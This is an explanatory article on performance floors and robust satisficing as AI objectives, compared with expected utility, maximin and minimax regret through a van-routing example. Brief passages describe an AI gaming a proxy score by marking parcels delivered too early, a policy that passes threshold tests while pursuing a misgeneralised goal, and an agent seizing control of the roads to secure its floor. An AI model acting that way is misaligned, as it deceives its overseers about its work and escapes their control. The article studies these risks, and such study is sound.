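# Performance floors across plausible environments as objectives for AI

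## What a performance floor is and which decision rules it competes with

A performance floor is a level of performance an AI system must reach in every environment its designers consider plausible. It competes with the more familiar objective of doing as well as possible on average, which decision theorists call maximising expected utility. Decision theorists study how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know, and they have argued about rival objectives since the 1940s. AI safety researchers continue this argument by asking which kind of objective leads a capable system to behave more safely, given that its designers may have misjudged the world or measured success badly.

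Supporters of robust satisficing prefer the option that stays good enough over the widest range of environments or probability assignments, and they use a performance floor to define "good enough". Defenders of expected utility reply that an average computed with honest probabilities already accounts for the bad cases. Advocates of minimax regret compare each policy with the best available in the same environment and try to keep the largest shortfall small. Advocates of worst-case guarantees judge each policy by its worst result.

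### Terms and a worked example

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. An *environment* is one way the world might be and respond to the agent. The *plausible set*, written $E$, contains the environments that the designers take seriously. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) calls such a list one of "known unknowns". Standard decision theory makes no provision for possibilities that the decision maker has failed to list, and neither do the four rules below.

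*Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and $V(\pi,e)$ is the average utility that policy $\pi$ obtains in environment $e$. A *prior*, $p(e)$, is the probability that the decision maker assigns to each environment before learning which one is real. *Deep uncertainty* means that the evidence does not support any single prior. *Regret* is how much less utility a policy obtains in an environment than the best available policy would obtain there. The floor is a number, $t$.

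Suppose a delivery company wants an AI system to route its vans, and the system's designers are choosing among three policies. They consider three environments plausible: normal traffic, snow, and a map with serious errors. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Normal traffic (probability 0.80) | Snow (0.15) | Wrong map (0.05) | Expected utility | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
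| Fast | 100 | 60 | 0 | 89 | 0 | 45 |
| Balanced | 70 | 55 | 42 | 66.35 | 42 | 30 |
| Cautious | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No policy in the table dominates another. Decision theorists agree, as Manski notes, that a chooser should discard dominated options, but they disagree about how to choose among the rest.

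### The four rules

*Expected utility maximisation* weights each score by the probability of its environment, adds up the results and takes the policy with the highest total:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{e \in E} p(e)\,V(\pi,e)$$

Fast has an expected score of 80 + 9 + 0 = 89 and wins easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this rule as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (rationality in the pursuit of given ends). The choice of Fast does not depend on the exact prior. If normal traffic and snow keep their 80 to 15 ratio, Fast stays ahead until the probability of a wrong map passes about 0.38, more than seven times the designers' estimate. So someone who objects to Fast must either strongly distrust the prior or think a score of 0 understates how bad the failure would be.

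*Maximin* dispenses with the prior. It gives each policy the score of its worst environment and takes the policy whose worst score is highest:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{e \in E} V(\pi,e)$$

The worst scores are 0, 42 and 45, so Cautious wins. The rule comes from the statistician Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald worked with losses instead of scores and so minimised the maximum loss, which is why many writers call the rule "minimax". He thought it reasonable when no prior exists or when the experimenter does not know it. He also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, the minimax choice is the best choice on average for some prior, which he called least favourable. In the van example, one such prior puts all its weight on the map being wrong, so maximin routes the vans as though the map were certainly wrong.

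That can mean forgoing a much larger payoff. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) illustrates this with four envelopes, of which the reader may open one. The second could hold as little as 2 dollars or as much as 500 million, while the third holds either 201 or 202 dollars. Maximin recommends the third because its guaranteed minimum (its "security level") is the highest of the four.

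The statistician Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, raised a more damaging objection. A man has a ladder that may be defective. If he replaces it, he loses 1 unit of utility whether or not it is defective. If he uses it, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Under maximin, he throws the ladder away no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound, because it could still be defective. Savage thought this absurd. A floor set at −1 has the same effect, because any test that can miss a defect leaves his average result in the defective case below −1.

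*Minimax regret* was Savage's alternative. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) records that he proposed it in 1951 because he found Wald's rule unduly conservative. The rule first computes regret in each environment and then takes the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$R(\pi,e) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',e) - V(\pi,e), \qquad \min_{\pi} \max_{e \in E} R(\pi,e)$$

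The best available scores are 100 in normal traffic, 60 in snow and 45 with a wrong map. Fast therefore has regrets of 0, 0 and 45, Balanced has 30, 5 and 3, and Cautious has 55, 15 and 0. Balanced wins because its largest regret, 30, is the smallest of the three. Cautious, the maximin choice, comes last because it gives up 55 points in normal traffic. Minimizing the largest regret also handles the ladder example better than maximin does. Buying a new ladder when the old one is sound has a regret of 2 units, so a free test that misses fewer than two defects in nine has a smaller largest regret than always buying a new ladder. The chooser may never learn how large the regret was. Savage disliked the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion", and wrote "loss" instead.

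Savage and Wald both let the chooser randomise. If the company can do so, the minimax-regret choice is to run Balanced with probability 5/8 and Fast with probability 3/8, which cuts the largest expected regret from 30 to 18.75. Randomising never raises expected utility above that of the best single policy, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The comparisons here use only the three policies, without randomising between them.

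The *performance floor* is a requirement that a policy either meets or fails:

$$V(\pi,e) \ge t \quad \text{for every } e \in E$$

At $t = 40$, Fast fails because of the wrong map, while Balanced and Cautious both pass. The floor does not choose between them.

### Strict floors, counting floors and what they leave open

The condition just given is the strict floor, which is closely related to maximin. A policy passes exactly when its worst score is at least $t$, so no policy passes if $t$ is above the best worst-case score, here 45. If $t$ is 42 or lower, the designers can choose Balanced or Cautious. If $t$ is above 42 but no higher than 45, only Cautious passes, and it is also the policy maximin selects. The practical difference between a floor and a worst-case rule therefore depends mostly on where the designers set $t$, since a floor well below the best worst-case score permits quite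 different behaviour from one close to it.

When no policy passes everywhere, designers can use a counting floor, which favors the policy that reaches $t$ in the most environments. At $t = 50$, Fast and Balanced both pass in normal traffic and snow, so they tie at two environments each. But with a wrong map, Balanced misses the floor by 8 points and Fast misses it by 50, a difference the count does not reflect. Weighting the environments by their probabilities does not help, since both policies pass with probability 0.95.

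In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) identify a further problem with counting. People turn to floors because they distrust probabilities, but a plain count gives every environment equal weight, which looks very much like a uniform prior. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who proposed a robustness measure of this kind in 1972, acknowledged that it amounts to maximising expected utility with equal probabilities and a utility of 1 for any acceptable outcome and 0 for any other.

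Analysts can also count priors instead of environments, measuring how many probability assignments keep a policy's expected utility above the floor. This breaks the tie at a floor of 50. If the probability of a wrong map varies from 0 to 1 while the probabilities of the other two environments keep their ratio, Fast is good enough up to a probability of about 0.47 and Balanced up to about 0.69, so Balanced is more robust. The method still needs a way to measure the size of a set of priors. Mogensen and Thorstad think that a defender can explain such a measure without treating it as a probability, though they are not sure how many readers the explanation will persuade. A related measure, info-gap robustness, starts from a best estimate and measures how far reality may depart from it before a policy can fall below its required level.

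Robust satisficing differs from satisficing in its original sense, which comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Simon's *satisficer* examines options one at a time and accepts the first that reaches a set level. A robust satisficer compares the options with each other and maximises the range of conditions over which its choice is good enough.

A floor also requires a choice of measure. The van company's floor of 40 is a fixed score, but analysts who advise governments on long-term policy often define "good enough" as low regret, which makes a policy's acceptability depend on the alternatives. Suppose the company accepts any policy whose regret never exceeds 40. Only Balanced passes. If an engineer then adds a fourth policy that scores 120 in normal traffic and 0 in the other environments, Balanced has a regret of 50 in normal traffic and fails, although its own scores have not changed. Mogensen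 and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold for this reason. They add that an outcome is still catastrophic even if every alternative would have been as bad.

Even a fixed floor is an incomplete rule, because it doesn't choose among the options that meet it. In Sniedovich's example the fourth envelope holds exactly 200 dollars, so a floor of 200 accepts it alongside the third envelope, which is certain to hold more. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that a defender can treat the floor as a necessary condition and use other grounds, such as dominance, to choose among the options that pass. Wald allowed something similar in 1950. Where some errors cause deaths and others only lose money, he let a statistician cap the probability of the deadly errors and apply the ordinary theory to the remaining procedures. If the van company does this, requiring 40 everywhere and then maximising expected utility, it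 chooses Balanced and gives up 22.65 points of expected utility compared with Fast. This hybrid is probably the most natural way to use a floor, and its second step again requires a prior and maximisation.

Because $V$ is an average, a policy can meet the floor even when some of its runs fall far below it. For example, a system that runs Cautious on eight days out of nine and Fast on the ninth averages exactly 40 when the map is wrong and more than 40 in the other environments. It meets the floor even though Fast, which it runs one day in nine, scores 0 when the map is wrong. Designers who want to rule this out have to apply the floor to each run, or to a low percentile of runs, rather than to the mean.

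### Floors in choice and floors in training

An agent can apply a floor when choosing among options by estimating how each would do in every plausible environment and discarding those that fall short. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar method that language models can use while generating an answer. It requires only that responses meet a threshold on secondary attributes such as harmlessness, instead of maximizing each attribute. These thresholds apply to the attributes of a response and not to a set of environments, so the method is evidence that thresholds are usable in practice but provides little evidence about robustness.

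Designers may instead apply a floor from outside, when deciding which policies to keep during training or approve for release. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), a paper on repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, mentions earlier work in which researchers looked for control policies above a set threshold rather than the optimal one. They did this to make their algorithm converge faster, not for safety.

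The difference matters because the two uses can fail in different ways. A floor inside the agent is only as reliable as the agent's own estimates, and the agent may take extreme measures to make sure it meets the floor. A floor applied by designers constrains a policy's test scores but not how the policy achieves them. Balanced might score 70, 55 and 42 because it has learned to deliver parcels safely. It might instead have learned another goal that happened to match safe delivery in training, and pursue that goal competently once the environment changes, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. It might even be a maximiser. Even if satisficing agents are safe, passing a threshold test does not show that a policy is safe, because the policy may not be a satisficer.

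### Why maximising a proxy is dangerous

Much of the interest in floors comes from a worry about proxies, which are measures or goals that stand in for what the designer wants but can differ from it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The problem is acute in reinforcement learning, where, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) explains, an agent learns what to do by trying to maximise a numerical reward signal. Suppose that the company's score counts parcels marked as delivered, and that 40 of the 100 points Fast earns in normal traffic come from parcels marked too early. Fast's true expected utility is then 57, below Balanced's 66.35, but a maximiser that uses only the score still chooses Fast. A policy can reach the top of the ranking by being good or by exploiting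 the error, and a search that covers more policies has more chances to find one that exploits it. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that AI safety researchers regard "hard optimizers" as potentially unsafe for this reason, and that the worry has led to interest in agents without an incentive to over-optimise. It gives the example of an agent that gathers resources alongside others, which designers might want to stop once it has what it needs.

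A floor of 40 rejects Fast in this example only because Fast scores below 40 when the map is wrong. If Fast scored 40 with a wrong map, it would pass despite its false deliveries.

The four positions disagree on three questions. The first is whether a threshold restrains a capable agent at all, since an agent that must be sure of reaching 40 may have as much reason to seize control of the roads as one that is trying to reach 100. The second is whether a floor helps when the designers have measured success wrongly, since an agent can reach a threshold on a bad measure just as it can maximize that measure. The third concerns the plausible set, because every figure in the table depends on the three environments that the designers of the van system listed. If the real environment is not on that list, none of the rules accounts for it, and if somebody with an interest in the outcome can remove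 the wrong-map environment, Fast passes a floor of 40 by 20 points.

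## The case for floors when probabilities are unknown

The designers of the van system put the probability of a wrong map at 0.05, and supporters of robust satisficing ask where that number came from. Suppose one pilot study suggests 0.05 and another, in a different city, suggests 0.6, and the designers have no good reason to trust either study more. At 0.05, Fast is the best policy, with an expected score of 89. At 0.6, if the probabilities of normal traffic and snow keep the same ratio, Fast's expected score falls to about 37, which is below the floor of 40 and the lowest of the three policies. Balanced still has an expected score of about 52.

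According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the core worry behind robust satisficing is that a policy that is best under a best-guess probability distribution may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other distributions that the evidence does not rule out. The worry is a reply to people like the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change does not fix all the probabilities but still advises governments to estimate them as well as they can and maximise expected value.

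Herbert Simon's reason for satisficing was more practical. *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim (2020), summarises it: people have poor information and process it poorly, which makes optimisation unreliable or infeasible. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, put more weight on the state of the evidence. They call a strategy robust if it does "relatively well—compared to alternatives" in many different plausible futures. Where risks are well defined, they accept expected utility and recommend looking for the optimal strategy. In 2011, the psychologist Barry Schwartz, Ben-Haim and a third author presented robust satisficing as a full alternative to maximising utility, with the goal of "maximizing the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome".

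Collecting more data will not always supply the missing probabilities. The economist George Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper separately argued that models of past behaviour can't fully predict future behaviour, because people act on what they know and nobody can predict what they will learn later. Ben-Haim (2012) repeats this argument in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, and adds that under severe uncertainty a probability distribution is quite likely to be wrong, especially about the rare events that the decision maker most wants to avoid.

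### Robust Decision Making step by step

Lempert and his colleagues turned this argument into a procedure, Robust Decision Making (RDM), around the year 2000. RDM analysts run a computer simulation many times, build a large database of possible futures and test every candidate strategy against all of them, whereas traditional scenario planners write two or three detailed stories about the future and plan for each.

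Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the procedure with a 2000 study in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise energy-efficient technology.

Robalino and Lempert began with a model that simulates a varied population of energy users. The users' decisions together affect the economy and government policy, which in turn affect what the users do later. Robalino and Lempert then chose three strategies to compare: a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together.

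Next they limited the model's parameters to plausible values. For some parameters the evidence supported a single figure, such as 280 parts per million for the concentration of carbon in the atmosphere before industrialisation. For others it supported only a range, such as 0 to 0.1 for the elasticity of economic growth with respect to the cost of energy. This left far too many combinations to simulate, so Robalino and Lempert used a genetic search algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate solutions, to find 1,611 combinations that could represent the rest. To make the results easier to interpret, they let only the five parameters that mattered most to the decision vary across these combinations and fixed the others at their mean values.

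They calculated the regret of each strategy in each of the resulting scenarios and looked for a strategy whose regret stayed low across all of them. They found that the combined policy can do better than a tax alone if energy users differ in their preferences and either the new technologies offer significant increasing returns to scale or users learn about a technology by adopting it.

Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only at this stage. They varied the probability that climate change causes high damage and the probability that the economy departs from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale, and mapped which strategy performed best. The combined policy was preferable whenever both probabilities were moderate or large. A government can use this result without agreeing on exact figures, because it only has to judge whether each probability is small.

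In the last step, the analyst looks for counterexamples. The 1,611 combinations are only a sample, so the analyst searches the full space of parameter values for cases where the recommended strategy does badly. These cases can suggest a new strategy or a better set of scenarios, and the analyst then repeats the process. This step may be the most useful part of RDM for a system like the van company's, because it lets the analyst revise the first list of environments.

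RDM leaves the choice of floor to its users. Mogensen and Thorstad found no account in the RDM literature of how small a "small" regret has to be. There is also no track record showing that the method leads to better long-run results. The studies of RDM they mention examine how people use and perceive the tools, and the policies in question will take decades to play out. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on argument.

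### How much error a policy can tolerate

Ben-Haim's info-gap theory measures robustness from a single best estimate of the environment instead of a list of scenarios. Let $U(h)$ be the set of environments that lie within a distance $h$ of that estimate. In the notation used for the four rules, the robustness of policy $\pi$ at floor $t$ is

$$\hat{h}(\pi,t) = \max\Big\{\,h : \min_{e \in U(h)} V(\pi,e) \ge t \Big\}$$

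A policy's $\hat{h}$ is the largest error in the estimate at which the policy is still certain to reach the floor $t$. A robust satisficer sets $t$ and chooses the policy with the largest $\hat{h}$.

Suppose the van company has an established routing policy and an experimental one. On the best estimate of traffic, the experimental policy scores 100 and the established policy 80. The experimental policy relies on detailed traffic forecasts, though, and can lose 4 points for every unit of error in the estimate, while the established policy can lose only 1. With an error of $h$, their guaranteed scores are $100 - 4h$ and $80 - h$, so their robustness is

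$$\hat{h}_{\text{exp}} = \frac{100 - t}{4}, \qquad \hat{h}_{\text{est}} = 80 - t$$

At a floor of 60, the experimental policy tolerates an error of 10 and the established policy an error of 20, so the company should keep the established policy. At a floor of 76, the experimental policy tolerates an error of 6 and the established policy an error of 4, so the company should switch. The ranking reverses at a floor of about 73.3, where both tolerate an error of about 6.7.

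The formulas also show that a policy has no robustness at its own estimated score. If the company requires 100, the experimental policy falls short if its estimated score is even slightly too high. Ben-Haim treats this as a general trade-off, in which a decision maker who demands better performance must accept less protection against error.

The van company faces what Ben-Haim calls an innovation dilemma, in which the current method may or may not meet critical needs, and a new method looks significantly better but is much more uncertain. His examples include new vaccines and farming technologies. Someone who chooses the option with the best predicted outcome will always pick the innovation, even when the need is modest. Ben-Haim thinks the choice should depend on what the decision maker requires. If the current method reliably meets that requirement, there is no reason to take the risk,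 and if it clearly does not, there is little to lose by changing.

He distinguishes this from planning for the worst case. Worst-case analysis suits problems where the analyst can identify a meaningful worst case. When the possible error has no known limit, he argues, the analyst can still work out how much error a decision would survive. Critics such as Sniedovich reply that info-gap theory examines only the neighbourhood of one estimate and is really a form of maximin.

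Info-gap theory also has a way to choose between equally robust policies. Ben-Haim defines a policy's *opportuneness* by the smallest error that could produce a much better outcome. Suppose that favourable errors in the traffic estimate can raise scores at the same rates as unfavourable ones lower them, and that the company would regard 110 as a windfall. The experimental policy could reach 110 with a favourable error of 2.5, while the established policy would need an error of 30. Opportuneness therefore favours the experimental policy at a floor of 73.3, where the two are equally robust.

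### When a robust choice is also a good bet

Ben-Haim also makes the stronger claim that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, and that a decision maker can identify it without knowing any probabilities.

In his simplest case, the company knows exactly what the established policy will score, for example 80. If the floor is 60, keeping that policy is certain to succeed, so no alternative can do better. If the floor is 90, keeping it is certain to fail, so switching cannot be worse. Either way, the company can pick an option that is at least as likely to succeed as the other, whatever the distribution of the experimental policy's score.

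Ben-Haim's lecture notes extend this to cases in which both scores are uncertain. Let $m$ be a policy's estimated score and $s$ the estimated size of its error, so that its robustness is $(m - t)/s$ for any floor $t$ up to $m$. Suppose the two scores follow distributions of the same shape, each with its own policy's $m$ as the mean and $s$ as the standard deviation. The probability of reaching the floor then depends only on $(m - t)/s$ and rises with it, so the more robust policy is also more likely to reach the floor, and the company can identify it without knowing the shape.

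For example, suppose that both scores are normally distributed. The experimental policy has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, and the established policy has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, which keeps the ratio of 4 to 1 between the standard deviations. The experimental policy then reaches a floor of 60 about 84 per cent of the time, and the established policy about 98 per cent. At a floor of 76, the figures are about 73 and 66 per cent. At both floors, the more robust policy is more likely to reach the floor.

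The experimental policy has the higher average score throughout, so the result favours the robust choice only if the company cares about reaching the floor and not about how far it exceeds it. The company also has to know the two policies' relative uncertainty, which may be hard to judge for a new technology.

Ben-Haim states a broader theorem for problems in which all the uncertainty comes from a single unknown number. The theorem also seems to require that errors in the same direction hurt both options. For example, the company might expect 100 vehicles an hour on a road and have to choose between a policy that fails above 120 and one that fails below 90. The first policy is more robust because it tolerates an error of 20, while the second tolerates only 10. But if the true figure is usually about 130, the first policy usually fails and the second usually succeeds.

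Ben-Haim also appeals to how people and animals behave. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, one urn holds 51 black balls and 49 white ones, and another holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when black wins, and they still prefer it when white wins. No single probability for the second urn can justify both choices. Ben-Haim explains them as attempts to secure an acceptable expected utility even if the perceived probabilities are wrong. He also cites a preliminary survey of 34 foraging studies, which suggests that many kinds of animal satisfice robustly, and argues that competition would have eliminated animals that bet badly. This is some evidence that the strategy works for species that have had a long time to adapt to their surroundings, but weaker evidence that it would work for a new system in an unfamiliar environment.

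### Counting "good enough" instead of "best"

Someone could accept all the worries about best guesses and still want to optimise, using one of several existing rules that work with a set of priors. One permissive rule allows any policy that is best under at least one prior in the set. Mogensen and Thorstad think this rule would probably allow all three strategies in the carbon-tax study, since each is best under some prior that fits the evidence. A more cautious rule chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest, so it judges each policy only by the most pessimistic prior for that policy.

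They object that these rules let one prior determine the choice even when many others in the set would support a different choice. Two tax policies might do equally well if markets behave as textbooks assume and equally badly if markets fail severely, while one does much better if markets fail moderately. A rule that considers only the extremes ranks the two policies as equals, and it could recommend the other one if that policy had a slight advantage at the extremes.

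In 1966, the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed considering every prior and choosing the policy that is best under the largest number of them. This rule is robust but not satisficing, so the case for satisficing needs a reason to count the priors under which a policy is good enough instead of those under which it is best.

Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to elections, in which each prior is a voter and each policy is a candidate. Starr's rule is like plurality voting, where voters name one favourite, while robust satisficing is like approval voting, where they name every candidate they find acceptable.

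In their example, 60 per cent of voters favour a policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40 per cent favour a tax alone. The combined policy wins under plurality voting. But if a second combined policy with a more generous subsidy joins the ballot and the 60 per cent split evenly between the two, each gets 30 per cent and the tax-only policy wins with 40, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Approval voting avoids this, because most voters who accept one combined policy would presumably accept the other.

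The problem is worse in decision theory than in politics because the way people divide up options is largely arbitrary. An engineer can turn one routing policy into a hundred by slightly varying a single setting, and under Starr's rule that alone could make all hundred lose. Approval voting avoids the problem if the threshold is fixed in advance and is low enough for voters to approve of more than their favourite. If they approve only of their favourite, approval voting gives the same result as plurality voting.

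This is a good argument against Starr's rule but a weaker one against expected utility. Adding a near-copy of one policy does not change the average score of any other, so a decision maker who averages over the priors avoids vote-splitting too. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge a similar gap, which is that approval voting may not be better than every voting method that needs no approval threshold. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to combining robustness with satisficing.

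### Targets and fragility in algorithms

Like the counting floor, approval voting ignores how far a policy falls short of the threshold. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, developed a version that takes the size of the shortfall into account. The decision maker sets a target, and an algorithm looks for the policy whose shortfall grows most slowly as reality departs from the estimated model. They state the problem in terms of costs. In terms of scores it is

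$$\min_{\pi,\;k \ge 0}\; k \quad \text{subject to} \quad t - V(\pi,P) \le k\,d(P,\hat{P}) \quad \text{for every } P$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the distribution observed in past data, $P$ is any distribution that might turn out to be true, and $V(\pi,P)$ is the policy's average score under $P$. The distance $d$ is usually the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the estimate is right, $P$ equals $\hat{P}$ and the distance is zero, so the policy must reach the target. Long and colleagues call the smallest possible $k$ the *fragility*.

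Fragility and info-gap robustness can give different results. Suppose the error in the van company's traffic estimate cannot exceed 20 units, and we apply the formula directly to the size of the error.

| Policy | Error tolerated at floor 60 | Error tolerated at floor 76 | Fragility at floor 60 | Fragility at floor 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Established | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |

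At a floor of 76, info-gap robustness ranks the experimental policy higher because it tolerates a larger error before falling short. Fragility ranks the established policy higher because its shortfall stays small. With an error of 20, the established policy would miss the floor by 16 points and the experimental policy by 56. A designer who worries more about disasters than near misses has reason to prefer the fragility measure.

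The main alternative to this method is distributionally robust optimisation. Its users choose a distance from the estimated distribution, then pick the policy with the best worst-case average score across all distributions within that distance. They get no protection against distributions farther away, and Long and colleagues point out that people find it hard to choose the distance. A target is easier to set, for instance as a percentage of the best score that the estimated model allows.

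Long and colleagues give an example about stocking parts, which can be illustrated with hypothetical numbers. Ten depots may each need up to 100 parts, although the best estimate is that none will need any. Stocking a part in advance costs 1 and an emergency delivery costs 2. A worst-case planner who considers a total demand of up to 400 plausible will stock nothing. Placing one part in every depot costs 10 but saves only 8 if the demand falls on just four depots, and if the planner stocks only a few depots, the demand may fall on the others. A planner who minimises fragility with a cost target of 100 puts ten parts in each depot. If four depots need 100 parts each, this plan costs 820, compared with 800 for stocking nothing. If all ten do, which the worst-case planner had ruled out, it costs 1,900 instead of 2,000. Minimising fragility accepts slightly higher costs within the range of demand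 considered plausible in exchange for some protection if demand exceeds it.

In tests on investment portfolios and a larger stocking problem, Long and colleagues found that their method did better than the alternatives on new data by several measures. They attribute this to the method reducing the *optimiser's curse*, in which the option that looks best on limited data tends to do worse than expected because errors in its favour often helped make it look best.

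Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, worked out when each method has the advantage. They bounded the extra loss a system suffers when conditions change after training. With ordinary training, the bound rises with the size of the change at a rate $L$, the steepest rate at which the loss can respond to changes in the data. With a target, the bound rises at a rate $k$, which is never greater than $L$, but it also includes a fixed penalty equal to the performance the designers gave up when they set the target. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) gave the first guarantee of this type, but that guarantee became much weaker as the number of variables grew.

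Li and colleagues found that worst-case optimisation does better when designers know how large the change will be but not its direction. The target-based method can do better when they know the direction but badly underestimate the size. In a stocking problem where demand rose much more than expected, the target-based method cost less when early orders were cheap, but its advantage shrank as they became more expensive.

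*Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly, specifies the possible states, actions and rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Small errors in those probabilities accumulate over many steps, so a policy that is optimal in the model can do badly in practice.

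Their algorithm first requires the planned return to reach a target $\tau$ under the estimated probabilities. The plan also has to be consistent, in the sense that the agent visits each state as often as the transition probabilities imply. When the true probabilities differ from the estimates, this consistency breaks down, and the algorithm minimises how quickly it does so:

$$\min \sum_{s} w_s k_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_s(u,p) \le k_s\,\ell(p,\hat{p}) \;\text{ for all } s \text{ and } p, \qquad r^{\top}u \ge \tau$$

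Here $u$ is how often the agent plans to take each action in each state, and $r^{\top}u$ is the resulting return. $g_s$ measures the inconsistency at state $s$, $w_s$ is the weight of that state, and $\ell$ is the distance between the possible probabilities $p$ and the estimates $\hat{p}$. The formula therefore limits the shortfall in return only indirectly, whereas a strict floor would limit it in every environment.

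Ruan and colleagues also relate this kind of satisficing to maximising. If the target equals the best return possible under the estimates, the algorithm produces the ordinary optimal policy, and no policy can meet a higher target. A lower target makes the policy more robust. In their experiments, the policies reached their targets, which were much higher than the returns a worst-case method could guarantee, and their average results were competitive with those of other methods.

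There seems to have been little follow-up in reinforcement learning. When Li and colleagues listed applications in August 2026, their example from that field was still the 2023 paper, which deals with a finite number of states and actions. Related work studies systems that search for good settings by trial and error. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin proved in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) that, under certain assumptions and a lenient definition of regret, their algorithm's cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of trials.

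Most of the recent progress has been in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. *Iterative Robust Satisficing* (ICML 2026) trains neural networks to reach a target accuracy while minimising fragility. The networks did better on minority and worst-performing groups without losing overall accuracy, in tasks that included image classification with many rare categories and data with misleading correlations. Each training step took about as much computation as in standard training, so the method may be practical for large models. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) applies the idea to combinations of models. The method in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) controls shortfalls in the outcomes that actually occur, whereas earlier versions controlled only the average, so it comes closer to a floor that applies to every run.

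## The case for expected utility and the critiques of info-gap theory

Broome thinks expected value theory is very well founded. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, his advice is to keep the theory and "do your best with probabilities and values". The van company can do this with its two conflicting pilot studies. If the designers trust the studies equally, they can average the two estimates of the probability of a wrong map, 0.05 and 0.6, to get 0.325. Fast then has an expected score of about 63 and Balanced about 59, so the company should run Fast.

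A supporter of robust satisficing will object that Balanced scores about 15 points higher than Fast if the second study is right. But Fast scores about 23 points higher if the first study is right. Anyone who cares only about the average score and prefers Balanced must therefore be giving the second study more than about 60 per cent of the weight, and a defender of expected utility will ask what justifies that weight.

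The company can also use expected utility to work out what more evidence is worth. Suppose a third study could settle which of the first two is right. The company would then run Fast in one case and Balanced in the other, for an expected score of about 71. The study is therefore worth up to about 7 points. A company that only wants an average of 40 would gain nothing from the study, because Balanced reaches 40 whichever of the first two is right.

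### How expected utility handles safety worries

Fast scores 0 when the map is wrong, and many people would not call a system safe if it accepted that risk. Defenders of expected utility treat this reaction as evidence that the designers have chosen the wrong inputs, and argue that they should correct the inputs and keep the rule.

They can start with the prior, and raise the probability of a wrong map if similar maps have failed more often than they assumed.

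Designers can also correct the utilities. Suppose a wrong map could send vans onto closed mountain roads, where drivers might die. Fast's score of 0 with a wrong map then badly understates the harm. If the probability of a wrong map is still 0.05, Balanced overtakes Fast once that score falls below −453. Designers who think a fatal crash is worse than that can enter a lower score and maximise expected utility as before.

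A third option is to bound the utility function. Suppose the company has contracts to deliver 60 units and gains nothing from delivering more. Every score above 60 then counts as 60, which gives Fast an expected utility of 57 and Balanced 58.35. Balanced has the higher expected utility with any cap from 46 to 71.

A risk-averse utility function has a similar effect, because each extra unit of score adds less utility than the one before. One standard form is

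$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-ax}$$

where $x$ is the score and a larger $a$ means more aversion to risk. With the original prior, and treating each score as certain within its environment, the company should choose Fast at $a = 0.02$, Balanced at $a = 0.05$ and Cautious at $a = 2$. As $a$ grows without limit, the choice approaches maximin.

So expected utility allows for a lot of caution, but it still differs from a strict floor when a failure is very unlikely. If the probability of a wrong map falls to 0.01, the company with a cap of 60 should switch back to Fast, while a floor of 40 still excludes Fast. Whether that favours the floor depends largely on how much the designers trust the 0.01 figure. They also need to know roughly how bad each failure is, but setting a floor requires a similar judgement.

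### Coherence arguments

Defenders of expected utility also argue that agents who use other rules will make inconsistent choices. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between gambles fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
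- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A after mixing both with the same third option in the same proportions.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.

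This theorem does not show that a sensible agent must meet the conditions. Philosophers often defend the conditions with *money pumps*. Suppose a manager prefers Fast to Balanced, Balanced to Cautious, and Cautious to Fast. A consultant could charge a small fee for each switch until the manager is back at the first policy with less money.

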